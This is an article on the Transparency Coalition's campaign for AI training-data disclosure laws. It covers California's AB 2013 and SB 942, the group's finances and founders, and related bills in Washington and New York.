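# The Transparency Coalition and the campaign for AI training-data transparency laws

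## The founders, the money and the argument for disclosure, 2023 to early 2024

The Transparency Coalition is a small nonprofit group in the Seattle area that presses American state legislatures to regulate artificial intelligence. Two technology executives, Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, started it in 2023. Their main demand was that companies that build AI systems be required to disclose what data they train them on. California passed a law roughly like this, AB 2013, in 2024, and the group has since taken up other AI bills in other states. The group consists of a charity and a lobbying arm, the Transparency Coalition Action Fund (Action Fund), which are legally separate but share founders, an address and a website.

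### Training data, and why developers stopped describing it

Training data is the text, images, sound and other material from which an AI model learns. The developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the examples well. For a chatbot, the examples are mostly web pages, books and computer code. Programs called scrapers copy much of this material from the web. Developers also license material from publishers, keep some of what their users type, and generate artificial examples, called synthetic data, often with another AI model.

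An outsider who has only the finished model cannot reconstruct a list of its training data, so if the developer does not disclose that list, hardly anyone else can. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it. Failing to extract a passage from a model therefore does not show that the developer left it out of the training set.

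Developers used to disclose more about their training data. OpenAI published the composition of the data for GPT-3, the model that underpinned ChatGPT's early success, but nothing comparable for its successor, GPT-4. In *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), Open Future attributes the change to competition, saying the leading companies gave up transparency to gain an edge on each other. The other common explanation is fear of lawsuits. Copyright owners have sued several developers for copying work without permission, and *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* describes the threat of litigation as a common reason why both companies and public-interest projects now share less.

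It matters which explanation is right, because forcing companies to disclose may take away an advantage they earned honestly if they are keeping quiet to protect it from competitors. Companies that keep quiet to avoid lawsuits would mostly lose the comfort of nobody knowing. Both motives are probably at work, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

### The founders

Eleveld spent five years as a US Navy submarine officer, aboard the USS Batfish, and then 25 years in software and data companies. The Transparency Coalition says he has been a chief executive four times, starting in 2000 with Vykor, which he co-founded. He took over Whitepages, the online directory, in 2016 and led the spin-off of its business arm as Ekata, an identity-verification company that Mastercard bought in 2021.

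Jaisimha earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Washington in 1996, working on statistical pattern recognition, a forerunner of today's machine learning. He then worked at RealNetworks, AOL, Microsoft, Amazon and several start-ups, including Appnique, which applied machine learning to mobile advertising. He returned to the university as an affiliate professor in September 2023, the same month the Action Fund was formed. Both men had built products on data about people, and neither came from a civil-liberties group or an authors' guild. Their complaint about AI was largely that it was poorly engineered.

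The idea came up by a campfire on Whidbey Island, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that interviewed the pair when the group was new. Jaisimha liked AI applied to constrained problems with well-chosen data, but had grown worried about inflated promises and the "sloppy nature of data collection practices". Eleveld argued that developers who have to license training data must count it as a cost of goods, so they narrow their projects to a particular job, such as detecting stage 3 pancreatic cancer, instead of trying to answer every question. He thought these narrower systems would be better for society.

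Jaisimha gave a more political reason in *A call for AI data transparency*, a profile for the University of Washington (Gillam, 2024). He said companies had set up whole departments for ethical AI, then shrunk or closed them under pressure to ship products and raise profits. He concluded that government had to step in, and that states could often do so faster than Washington, D.C. Both founders saw social media as the precedent, and Eleveld told California legislators in 2024 that they should not repeat the inaction of its early years.

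### Two bodies and their money

The founders set up two organisations because of American tax law. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely for its social purpose, but donors cannot deduct their gifts. A 501(c)(3) charity can offer the deduction but may do only limited lobbying. The founders began with a 501(c)(4), the Action Fund, so that they could lobby freely. In April 2024 they added the charity, Transparency Coalition AI, for research and public education. In practice, education and lobbying are closely related. The Transparency Coalition's appeal to donors lists one-on-one conversations with policymakers and testimony at committee hearings as work that tax-deductible gifts support, and assigns "state government lobbying" to the Action Fund.

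The two start dates are also why accounts of the group's founding disagree. Siviq's *Transparency Coalition Action Fund*, an online copy of the Action Fund's first tax return, gives a start date of September 14, 2023. The charity's first return begins on April 3, 2024. Together the returns cover about the first fifteen months of the group. Gillam dates the founding to October 2023.

| Body | Period | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
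|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund | September 14 to December 31, 2023 | $250,168 | $120,820 | $129,348 |
| Action Fund | 2024 | $200,311 | $259,902 | $69,757 |
| Transparency Coalition AI | April 3 to December 31, 2024 | $459,222 | $268,310 | $190,912 |

The Coalition took in $635,533 in 2024 and spent $504,212. These totals are each $24,000 less than the sum of the two 2024 rows, which count a payment from the Action Fund to its sister charity twice in both income and spending. Siviq's copy of the Action Fund's return lists the money as a payment to affiliates, and its copy of the charity's return lists it as income under expense reimbursement.

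Jaisimha's pay could also be counted twice by mistake, because both returns show the full $120,000. He received $40,000 of it from the Action Fund and $80,000 from the charity. The filings give his first name as Mysore. He had also received $30,000 from the Action Fund in the last months of 2023. Eleveld received no pay in either year. Much of the remaining money went to contractors, consultants, communications and public relations. The charity spent $60,564, more than a fifth of its budget, on outside fundraising consultants.

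The sources of the money are mostly unknown. Eleveld told GeekWire that he and his wife were putting up the seed money, so they probably gave at least part of the Action Fund's $250,000 in contributions for 2023, but the public copies of the returns omit donors' names. A charity must also report the total amount by which private donors' gifts exceeded a per-donor threshold of 2 percent of its total support, but it may exclude gifts made through other public charities. Transparency Coalition AI's threshold was about $9,200, and it reported an excess of $816 on contributions of $435,000. Either several dozen people gave modest sums, or much of the money came through public charities, such as the donor-advised funds that wealthy Americans often use. The second seems more likely for a group less than a year old, though the return isn't enough to confirm it. Information from the donor's side identifies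 one later gift. Grantable's *Transparency Coalition Ai* lists a 2025 grant of $32,500 from the Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy.

The two founders were the only members of the Action Fund's board until May 2025, when the Transparency Coalition (2025) announced four appointments. Casey Mock joined the Action Fund's board after handling state tax policy at Amazon and then public policy at the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit. The charity's board gained Christy Johnson of the firm Artemis Connection; Leigh McMillan, who runs Eleveld's old company Whitepages; and Yoko Miyashita, chief executive of the cannabis website Leafly. Miyashita was previously general counsel of the picture agency Getty Images, where she led an antitrust campaign against Google on behalf of creators.

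### The case for disclosure

The Transparency Coalition builds its case on the argument that developers can disclose their training data and still protect their trade secrets, as Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on every can but keeps its recipe secret. Its *FAQ* on trade secrets makes the comparison most fully, likening datasets to flour, eggs and water, and the developer's secrets to the preparation and the heat. Developers reply that the list of ingredients is itself a secret, an objection they raised against AB 2013. The comparison also assumes that disclosure is useful, which is true only if training data shapes what a model does, secrecy about the data hides real wrongs, and people can act on what they learn from it.

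Few people doubt that training data affects a model's outputs. For example, a model won't learn Finnish from a dataset that contains none. In *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024), the proceedings of an expert discussion, available on a US government website, one participant, Dr. Jernite, observed that tests of finished models were not yet mature enough to guarantee trustworthy results, so anyone deciding whether to deploy a model still had to look at its data.

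Gillam reports that Jaisimha believes indiscriminate collection makes AI systems prone to hallucinations (confident statements that are false) and that a curated dataset makes them less so. The profile gives no measurements. Wickell explains hallucinations differently in *Privacy Harms in the AI Age*, the Coalition's own 2024 report. Language models learn to produce plausible answers, whether or not they are true, and may compress their data so heavily that details are lost and the model fills the gaps. Both causes would remain even if the dataset had no errors. Wickell also repeats the industry's rule of thumb that more data makes a better model, which is hard to reconcile with the founders' preference for small, curated datasets.

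Bias looks like a better example, since a model that has seen few examples of some group will often do badly by it. But Shen and colleagues conclude that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can compensate for a lopsided dataset by giving the scarce examples more weight, and the algorithm's design also affects the result. An ingredients list therefore gives a buyer only weak clues about a model. Someone with a peanut allergy knows what "peanuts" on a label means, but nobody can tell from the name "Common Crawl", a vast collection of web text, what a chatbot will get wrong.

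There is more evidence for the claim that secrecy hides real wrongs. Wickell, a privacy lawyer who advises the Coalition, gathers the evidence on personal information. Researchers showed in 2023 that image generators could reproduce individual pictures from their training data. The same year, the Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings to train its Alexa assistant after parents had asked the company to delete them. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* lends some support to Eleveld's preference for smaller systems. It argues that models which depend on massive datasets pose a broader set of privacy risks than systems that use limited ones.

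Wickell overreaches in places, for example by asserting that every AI model can regurgitate any data it has processed. Shen and colleagues cite work in which even deliberate extraction does not recover everything. Wickell's more interesting remark is that many companies may not know what their own scrapers have collected. Such a company cannot truthfully fill in a label, but a legal duty to do so might make it find out. This is perhaps the best argument for disclosure in the report, although Wickell does not quite make it.

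The Coalition's most concrete proposal is a Data Declaration, a form with sixteen fields for each dataset. The template in the Transparency Coalition's *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration* has fields for the dataset's name, owner, size, licence and dates, and yes-or-no fields for copyrighted material, personal information and synthetic data. Other people had proposed fuller formats for documenting datasets, such as the data card, which covers 31 themes according to the Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief*.

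Suppose an illustrator suspects that an image generator was trained on her work. She can learn from the form that a dataset of images contains copyrighted material and that the developer claims fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. She had probably guessed that already, and she needs to know whether her own pictures are in the dataset. Shen and colleagues use the term membership access for a system that lets someone submit a document and find out whether it was in the training data. They found no current policy that requires it. If the courts decide that training is fair use, even confirmation that her pictures were used would not protect her. A general description, if true, is still enough for a customer who wants to avoid products built on personal data, or for an official who wants to see whether a developer drew on varied sources.

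Wickell's report documents two further obstacles to privacy. The first is that deleting someone's details from a dataset does not remove them from a model that has already learned from it, and retraining costs tens of millions of dollars. In Wickell's words, "Once seen, it cannot be unseen." Disclosure might deter future misuse, but it does little for people whose details are already in the data.

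The second obstacle is the courts. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly labelled people as potential terrorists. The Supreme Court let only those whose reports had been sent to third parties sue for damages, because the others had suffered no concrete harm. A court could easily reject a suit for the same reason if someone learned from a Data Declaration that a developer had used their information. Wickell wants legislators to let people sue over the violation alone. But by Wickell's own summary of an earlier case, *Spokeo v. Robins*, a court may demand proof of harm even where the legislature has not. State courts set their own rules on who may sue, so the proposal has better prospects there than in federal court.

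Developers could make false disclosures. The Coalition answers that a false declaration would break the law and give consumers and competitors a way to punish developers who lie. Food labels offer a test of this argument, and Shen and colleagues report a discouraging record. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Officials later stopped random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency secured two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors sometimes step in, as when the juice maker POM Wonderful won the right at the Supreme Court in 2014 to sue Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink. But AI developers have no equivalent of a laboratory juice test to identify the datasets behind a rival's finished model.

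Accurate labels also help only if buyers can choose another product. In January 2026, Shen and colleagues wrote that developers commonly train on as much of the internet as they can get, so every model that is good at writing news may depend on copyrighted text. The narrower AI that Eleveld hoped for had not replaced this approach, and a disclosure rule gives developers no direct reason to switch. His argument depends on developers having to pay for data. A licensing requirement would make them pay, and losing a series of lawsuits might too. A published summary of training data might help the plaintiffs in those lawsuits.

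The argument is stronger for professional readers than for the shopper with the can of Coke. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for everyone else. The Coalition expects businesses that deploy AI to demand Data Declarations from suppliers, much as they now demand SOC 2 reports, the standard security audits of software companies. These businesses have lawyers and can refuse to sign. But outside auditors write SOC 2 reports, while developers would fill in their own Data Declarations, at least until the third-party checks the Coalition hopes for exist. The founders saw the need for such checks early. The possible laws they discussed with GeekWire included audits of training data and a rule that developers get consent before using personal or copyrighted material. Wickell wanted regulators to have direct access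 to the data itself.

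## How California passed AB 2013 in 2024

Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic state Assembly member from Thousand Oaks, introduced AB 2013 on January 31, 2024, when the Action Fund was four and a half months old. The bill had to pass a committee and then the full house in both the Assembly and the Senate. Because the Senate changed the text, the Assembly had to vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The official history in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) shows no close votes.

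| Date in 2024 | Stage | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 1 |
| May 20 | Assembly floor | 56 | 8 |
| June 25 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 10 | 1 |
| August 26 | Senate floor | 38 | 0 |
| August 27 | Assembly concurrence | 75 | 0 |

Legislators narrowed the bill considerably between May, when eight Assembly members voted against it, and August, when none did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28.

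### A bill that grew, then shrank

LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) reproduces the original text, which was short and covered every kind of AI. It would have required developers to name each dataset's source or owner, define its categories of data, and say when the data was collected and when they first and last used it. They would also have had to say whether they had bought or licensed the dataset or found it in the public domain. A sixth item covered synthetic data.

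Irwin first made the bill more demanding. Her April 22 amendments doubled the list to twelve topics, adding the size of each dataset and whether it contained copyrighted material or personal information. Developers would also have had to give sample values from the data, describe how they had cleaned it, and trace merged datasets back to the originals. The amendments extended "training" to include testing, validation and fine-tuning (training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of examples). Later amendments kept the twelve topics but reduced what developers had to say about them.

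| | Introduced, January 31 | Amended, April 22 | Enacted, September 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | All AI | Generative AI only |
| What developers describe | Each dataset | Each dataset | The datasets, in a high-level summary |
| Topics | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Older systems | No cut-off | No cut-off | Only releases and updates since January 1, 2022 |
| Exemptions | None | Security | Security, aircraft, federal national security |

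### Industry's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, writing on behalf of trade associations that included TechNet, a technology lobby. Their position was "oppose unless amended". Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, opposed the bill outright.

CalChamber and TechNet wanted the bill to cover only high-risk AI. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), TechNet's group argued that disclosure for low-risk systems burdened businesses "for little to no benefit to the public". The group also complained that the definition of AI could cover simple regression models, and asked for wording about "varying levels of autonomy", although the Assembly had already added nearly the same words to the bill in May. The California Labor Federation argued for a broad bill because AI systems were helping to decide who gets hired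 and how employers rate their workers.

Irwin never accepted the high-risk limit that industry had asked for. On August 19, the Senate instead restricted the bill to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or sound resembling their training data. AB 2013 therefore covers an app that draws cartoons but not a program that scores job applicants without generating content, even though the scoring program may do great harm. The change removed most of what the Labor Federation's letter had been about, although the Federation still supported the bill. The Coalition lost less, because both founders had focused their testimony on the large developers of generative AI. The change also excluded companies like Eleveld's last one, which he said used what is now called predictive AI.

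The amendment seems to have satisfied much of the opposition. In June, Senate staff listed eleven opponents, five of them from the insurance, banking and land title industries, which have more reason to worry about predictive models than about chatbots. On August 20, the day after the amendment, staff listed only Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association. They had dropped CalChamber from the list but still called it an opponent elsewhere in the same analysis, apparently in a sentence left over from June.

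The dispute over trade secrets was harder to settle. Ronak Daylami, CalChamber's lobbyist, told the Assembly privacy committee on April 30 that a developer's selection of data is itself proprietary because it reflects expertise and judgment. Chamber of Progress warned that disclosure could expose business strategy. Eleveld answered that "Most of the trade secrets are actually in the processing of the data", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). He pointed out that OpenAI had already announced licences with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and the Financial Times.

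Jaisimha went further before the Senate Judiciary Committee in June, calling the trade-secret objection "a false narrative", according to *California’s Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*, the Transparency Coalition's own account of the hearing. He argued that developers largely build their models from the same data, and that the models differ because of the ingenuity that goes into training them. He also asked why companies loudly announce every licensing deal if their data is secret.

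I don't think these replies fully answer the objection.

A company that announces a deal with the Associated Press has revealed only one of its data sources. If developers do use the same data, their summaries will look much alike, and customers will struggle to use them for comparing products, one of Irwin's stated reasons for the bill. The April text also required developers to describe any cleaning and processing of the data, which is where Eleveld said the secrets were.

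The committee's staff took the objection more seriously. Their analysis for the April hearing, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), concedes that the required details might be harmless individually but could together let a competitor infer what went into a model. Staff therefore proposed replacing "a description of each dataset" with "a high-level summary of the datasets". Irwin accepted the change, and Daylami thanked the committee for it, though she still wanted more. The Senate later dropped the requirements for sample values and the history of merged datasets. It also required developers to state only whether they had cleaned the data, and why, instead of describing the cleaning.

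Changing "each dataset" to "the datasets" probably weakened the bill more than any other change of wording. Under the April text, a developer would have had to identify which datasets contained copyrighted work. The enacted text appears to allow one answer for all the datasets. In its own Data Declaration, the Coalition asks for separate answers about each dataset.

Industry did not get an exemption for trade secrets. In its publication *AB 2013*, the law firm Perkins Coie called the omission unusual and expected it to make compliance difficult. The issue later reached the courts.

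Daylami's other main complaint was the burden on developers, especially for systems already in use. She said a business could not comply if it had not kept the necessary records when it built a system years earlier. Eleveld told the committee that the requirements were not heavy-handed and would not hold back small businesses, but his only evidence was his experience of running such companies. Committee staff saw no reason to exempt products that Californians were already using, though they conceded that developers might not know when they had first and last used a dataset.

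The Senate dropped the date of last use and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range. In June it also added a provision allowing developers of systems released before 2025 to rely on whatever information was reasonably available or, if they found none, to describe how they had searched. The August amendments removed this provision and instead excluded systems released before 2022. A developer with a poorly documented model from 2023 would therefore have been better off under the June text than under the final law.

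Some developers may lack records of their training data because they chose not to keep them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted research that found many companies do not document their training data, even internally, because they fear finding personal information or copyrighted material in it.

CalChamber also doubted that disclosure would be useful, since a buyer cannot tell from a model's training data whether it will do a particular job well. Irwin replied that consumers could use the information to compare systems, decide how far to trust them, and guard against their weaknesses. The weak link between datasets and bias gives CalChamber's argument some support. But the argument does not apply to people who want to know whether a company used personal or copyrighted material, because their complaint is not about performance.

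Two smaller objections did not change the bill. Chamber of Progress objected to the phrase "but not be limited to" before the list of topics, because it left developers unsure what else they had to disclose. The phrase is still in the law. CalChamber wanted the bill to expressly rule out private lawsuits, but committee staff thought this was unnecessary.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) defines a developer as a person, partnership, company, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for members of the public to use, whether or not they pay. Affiliated companies and a hospital's medical staff do not count as members of the public, so a hospital that builds a system only for its doctors does not have to post anything.

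A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that materially changes what a generative AI system does or how well it performs. Retraining and fine-tuning count if they have that effect. A company that fine-tunes another firm's model and offers the result to the public therefore seems to be a developer, and Perkins Coie reads the law this way. The Assembly's final analysis, however, described the duty as applying only to the original developer, even if someone else fine-tunes the system later. The statute covers data "used by the developer", so perhaps each company must disclose information only about the data it used itself, but the text does not make this clear.

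Developers had until January 1, 2026 to post documentation on their websites for systems and substantial modifications released since January 1, 2022. That period includes the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. From then on, they must post before each new system or substantial modification becomes available to Californians. The high-level summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
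2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range, or an estimate for datasets that keep changing;
4. the types of data points, meaning the types of labels in labelled datasets and the general characteristics of unlabelled ones;
5. whether the datasets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
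6. whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of people without identifying individuals;
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them, and for what purpose;
10. the period in which the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
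11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used, or continues to use, synthetic data.

AB 2013 uses the broad definition of "personal information" in California's consumer privacy law, which includes browsing history, location and inferences about a person's character. AB 2013 does not define "data" or "dataset". Goodwin (2025), another law firm, thinks the terms cover any item used in training, including creative works, because AB 2013 refers to data "protected by copyright" and American copyright protects creative expression rather than bare data points.

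An earlier version of the fifth topic referred to protected data "requiring the purchase or licensure of the data", but the Senate deleted those words in June. If they had stayed, a developer that disclosed such data might have seemed to admit that it needed a licence, a point AI companies dispute in copyright suits. The final wording lets a developer acknowledge that its data includes copyrighted work and still maintain that its use was lawful.

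The law exempts three kinds of generative AI:

- systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, for example by detecting data breaches or fraud, or by protecting people's physical safety;
- systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace;
- systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity.

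The law still covers a general-purpose chatbot that a bank uses to detect fraud, because fraud detection is not the chatbot's sole purpose.

AB 2013 contains no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. The Assembly committee's staff expected enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. Leaving out an enforcement agency may have helped the bill pass. Staff classed AB 2013 as having no fiscal effect, so it never went to the appropriations committees, which review bills that cost the state money. A related bill, AB 3204, would have required organisations that train AI on personal information to register with the state's privacy agency and pay a fee, but it stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

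### The Coalition's part

The Coalition supplied witnesses at both committee hearings. In the Assembly, Irwin introduced Eleveld as her primary witness, and nobody else testified in support that day. His background as a software executive probably helped, because it made him harder to dismiss as someone who didn't understand the industry. In the Senate, Jaisimha said the public knew more about a pack of gum than about AI models.

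The Coalition says it also helped with the bill's text. According to its article *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*, the founders "worked closely with the bill's sponsors" and suggested ways to strengthen and clarify the bill. After the signing, Eleveld said in the Coalition's *Big win for AI transparency* (2024) that the group had "partnered closely" with Irwin and her team. Neither account identifies any wording the Coalition proposed.

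The legislature's records show a more modest role for the Coalition. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and an outside group that proposes one is its sponsor. Committee staff in both houses called AB 2013 "author-sponsored", meaning that no outside group was its official source. They listed the Coalition as one of five supporting organisations in April and one of ten in August, alongside much larger ones such as the Labor Federation and the California Democratic Party. The Senate analyses singled out the Coalition and the Labor Federation when summarising the support, but the supporters' letters that staff quoted came from other groups.

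Irwin's office quite possibly took suggestions from the Coalition, and such conversations seldom leave a public record. The April amendments added several topics that also appear in the Data Declaration, including copyright and personal information. The overlap isn't strong evidence of the Coalition's influence, because the Coalition could have modelled the Declaration on the bill. The best-documented change, the high-level summary, came from committee staff and pleased the bill's opponents. On this evidence, the Coalition was a useful ally to Irwin but cannot claim to have originated the bill.

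The coalition's last effort was a joint letter, sent on September 24, urging Newsom to sign (Transparency Coalition, 2024). The other signatories were the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the National Music Publishers Association, the Dataset Providers Alliance and IGGY Ventures. Several of them represented people or companies that could hope to be paid for training data, but the letter put less emphasis on this interest than on transparency, innovation and privacy. Newsom signed four days later, though nothing in the public record shows that the letter changed his mind. By Perkins Coie's count, he signed 17 AI bills in about a month, including SB 942, on labelling AI-generated content, and vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047.

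The Coalition called AB 2013 the first American law to make developers publish basic information about their training data. Senate staff had found no earlier California legislation on the subject, and a similar proposal in Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, had not become law. Eleveld compared the required summary to the nutrition label on a cereal box. Nutrition labels must follow a standard format, but AB 2013 does not set one for the summaries. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group that supported the bill, had warned in April that without rules on format, companies might post documents "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer".

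## Other state bills and the fight over federal preemption, 2024 to 2026

### SB 942 and the marking of AI-generated content

In September 2024, Newsom signed a second AI transparency law, SB 942, by state senator Josh Becker. It concerns the images, video and sound that AI systems generate, while AB 2013 concerns training data. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), SB 942 covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. The law does not require marks on AI-generated text, such as a chatbot's essay.

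The *California AI Transparency Act* (California Legislature, 2024) requires each provider to offer a free tool that anyone can use to check whether the provider's own system created or altered a picture or recording. The tool also shows any provenance data, which records where the file came from. To make this possible, the system must put a hidden mark in every image, video or sound file, giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer a visible label, but the user can decline it. Someone who wants to pass off a fake as real will do so, leaving viewers dependent on the hidden mark.

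Unlike AB 2013, SB 942 sets a penalty, which Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* lists as $5,000 per violation. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the hidden mark must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

Each tool recognises only its own maker's output, so a person with a suspicious video might have to try a dozen of them. AB 853, which Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, partly fixes this. It requires large platforms to detect provenance data themselves and show it to users, as CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) explains. It also postponed the original law from January 1 to August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

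| Starting | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | AI systems with over 1 million monthly users | Detection tool, hidden marks, optional visible labels |
| January 1, 2027 | Online platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect provenance data and show it to users |
| January 1, 2027 | Sites that host AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the marks |
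| 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Build provenance marks into the devices |

SB 942 is in force for AI providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) enters into force*. The law does not yet apply to anyone else. Legislators proposed further changes in 2026, including AB 2713, which AI Law Wiki's *United States State Legislation* lists as an adjustment to the provenance rules.

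The Coalition supported SB 942, but the outsider documented as helping to write it was Tom Kemp, an author and technology entrepreneur. The Coalition's *Two AI transparency bills get first hearing in Washington legislature* (2025) credits him with collaborating on the bill.

### Washington

The Coalition began work in its home state, Washington, before AB 2013 passed. In February 2024 Jaisimha testified before two House committees in favor of SB 5838, a bill to create an AI task force under the state attorney general. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024), supporters at the first hearing suggested an amendment on "the appropriate and legal use of training data". Staff did not record which of the six supporting witnesses suggested it, though it was most likely Jaisimha.

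The committee added training data to the subjects on which the task force had to make recommendations. Its definition covered only "labeled data", although developers train chatbots mostly on text that nobody has labelled. The Appropriations Committee then replaced this amendment with its own, which added other subjects to the task force's list.

The Coalition says it had more influence on the next two bills, working closely with Representative Clyde Shavers and the committee chair, Cindy Ryu, to shape them for the 2025 session. HB 1168 was modeled on AB 2013, and HB 1170 was modeled on SB 942. Shavers represents Whidbey Island, where the founders had their campfire conversation.

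Jaisimha told the committee in January 2025 that companies everywhere were already preparing to comply with California's law, so HB 1168 would give Washington residents the same protection at little extra cost. This argument also weakens the case for the bill, because Washington residents could read the summaries developers would post publicly for California, and Washington could add only enforcement.

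Under the version of HB 1168 described in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1168* (2025), the attorney general could sue a developer for $5,000 per day of violation, after giving it 45 days to fix any problem that it could fix. But the committee dropped two of the twelve topics in California's AB 2013, so developers would not have to disclose whether their datasets included copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or when they had collected the data. It also excluded companies that use another firm's model without substantially modifying it. The Coalition says Shavers amended the bill to bring it closer to what local technology lobbyists would accept. If so, dropping the copyright topic was a large concession, since copyright owners had been among the Coalition's main allies in California.

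The concessions did not win over the bill's opponents. The Association of Washington Business, the Washington Technology Industry Association, TechNet and the Washington Retail Association had testified against it. They wanted legislators to wait for the task force, and pointed out that California has a full-time legislature that can work on a bill all year. Washington's sessions last a few months, so a drafting mistake there can go uncorrected until the following winter.

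Chamber of Progress, which had opposed AB 2013 outright, gave neutral testimony through Robert Singleton, the only neutral witness. Staff listed a comparison between training data and nutrition labels under this testimony. The comparison is the Coalition's favourite argument, so staff may have put it in the wrong place, or Singleton, an industry lobbyist, may have made it himself.

The committee approved HB 1168 by 8 to 5 on January 28. The bill then needed approval from the House Appropriations Committee, because the attorney general's office expected enforcement to cost $1.6 million in the first two years. Washington faced a budget shortfall of $10 billion to $15 billion. Appropriations heard the bill on February 25, with Jaisimha testifying again, but the bill died there three days later without a vote.

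The Transparency Coalition's *Tech lobby and a tight budget end bid* (2025) blames the bill's failure on both lobbying and the budget, and adds that "a few key Democrats" were unwilling to support it. It gives figures for the budget problem but doesn't identify the Democrats or describe what lobbyists told them. AB 2013 had avoided the budget problem by not naming an enforcer. Legislators who copy it can add one, but they then have to fund enforcement.

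The Washington State AI Task Force's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Interim Report* (2025), released in time for the 2026 session, recommended that developers publish information on the "provenance, quality, quantity and diversity" of their datasets. It also called for them to explain how they process data to reduce errors and bias, which goes further than AB 2013. The report removed the opponents' best reason for waiting. A new training-data bill, HB 2503, had cleared its first committee by late January, according to JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026).

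Washington still has no training-data transparency law. PIA Western Alliance, an insurance agents' association, later listed training-data transparency among the task force recommendations whose bills had "stalled/died". HB 1170 got further. The House passed it in February 2026, as the Washington House Democrats' *House Passes Shavers' bill on AI content notification* (2026) announced, and sent it to the Senate. The legislature enacted HB 2225, which requires companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends, to disclose that they are AI and include protections for minors.

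### New York and the count of training-data laws

New York's legislature came closer than Washington's to copying AB 2013. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act* (A6578) in March 2025, and state senator Andrew Gounardes carried it in the Senate. The bill repeats AB 2013's twelve topics almost word for word and would require developers to post their summaries by January 1, 2027.

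| | California AB 2013 | Washington HB 1168, as amended | New York A6578 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must disclose whether data is copyrighted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must disclose when data was collected | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exempts security systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalty in the text | None | $5,000 a day | None |
| Enforcer in the text | None | Attorney general | None |
| Result | Law since 2024 | Died in February 2025 | Passed both houses by June 2026 |

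The New York Senate passed the bill on June 4, 2026. FastDemocracy's *A 6578* lists the bill's return to the Assembly that day as the last action and shows no signature or veto from Governor Kathy Hochul. If the Coalition influenced this bill, it probably did so through the California model.

No other state appears to have enacted a law like AB 2013 in the two years after Newsom signed it, so New York would be the first after California if it enacted one.

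A recent veto suggests that Hochul might hesitate to sign A6578. On November 20, 2026, she rejected a bill that would have made generative AI systems warn users that their answers may be wrong. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously, but trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others lobbied against it on constitutional grounds. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Hochul objected to the bill covering all generative AI "regardless of context", including art and fiction. A6578 is nearly as broad, but it requires a page on the developer's website rather than a warning to users, so her reasoning applies only in part.

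### A wider agenda

In February 2025, less than five months after AB 2013 became law, the Transparency Coalition's *Legislative update* (2025) listed eleven bills the group was backing in six states. Only two, HB 1168 in Washington and AB 412 in California, would have required disclosure of training data.

AB 412, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have gone further than AB 2013 by requiring developers to tell copyright owners when their works were in a training set and to provide a tool for asking about a particular work. The Coalition had been calling for such a tool since AB 2013 passed, and Jaisimha also wanted one for requesting deletion. Deletion would be much harder once a developer had trained the model.

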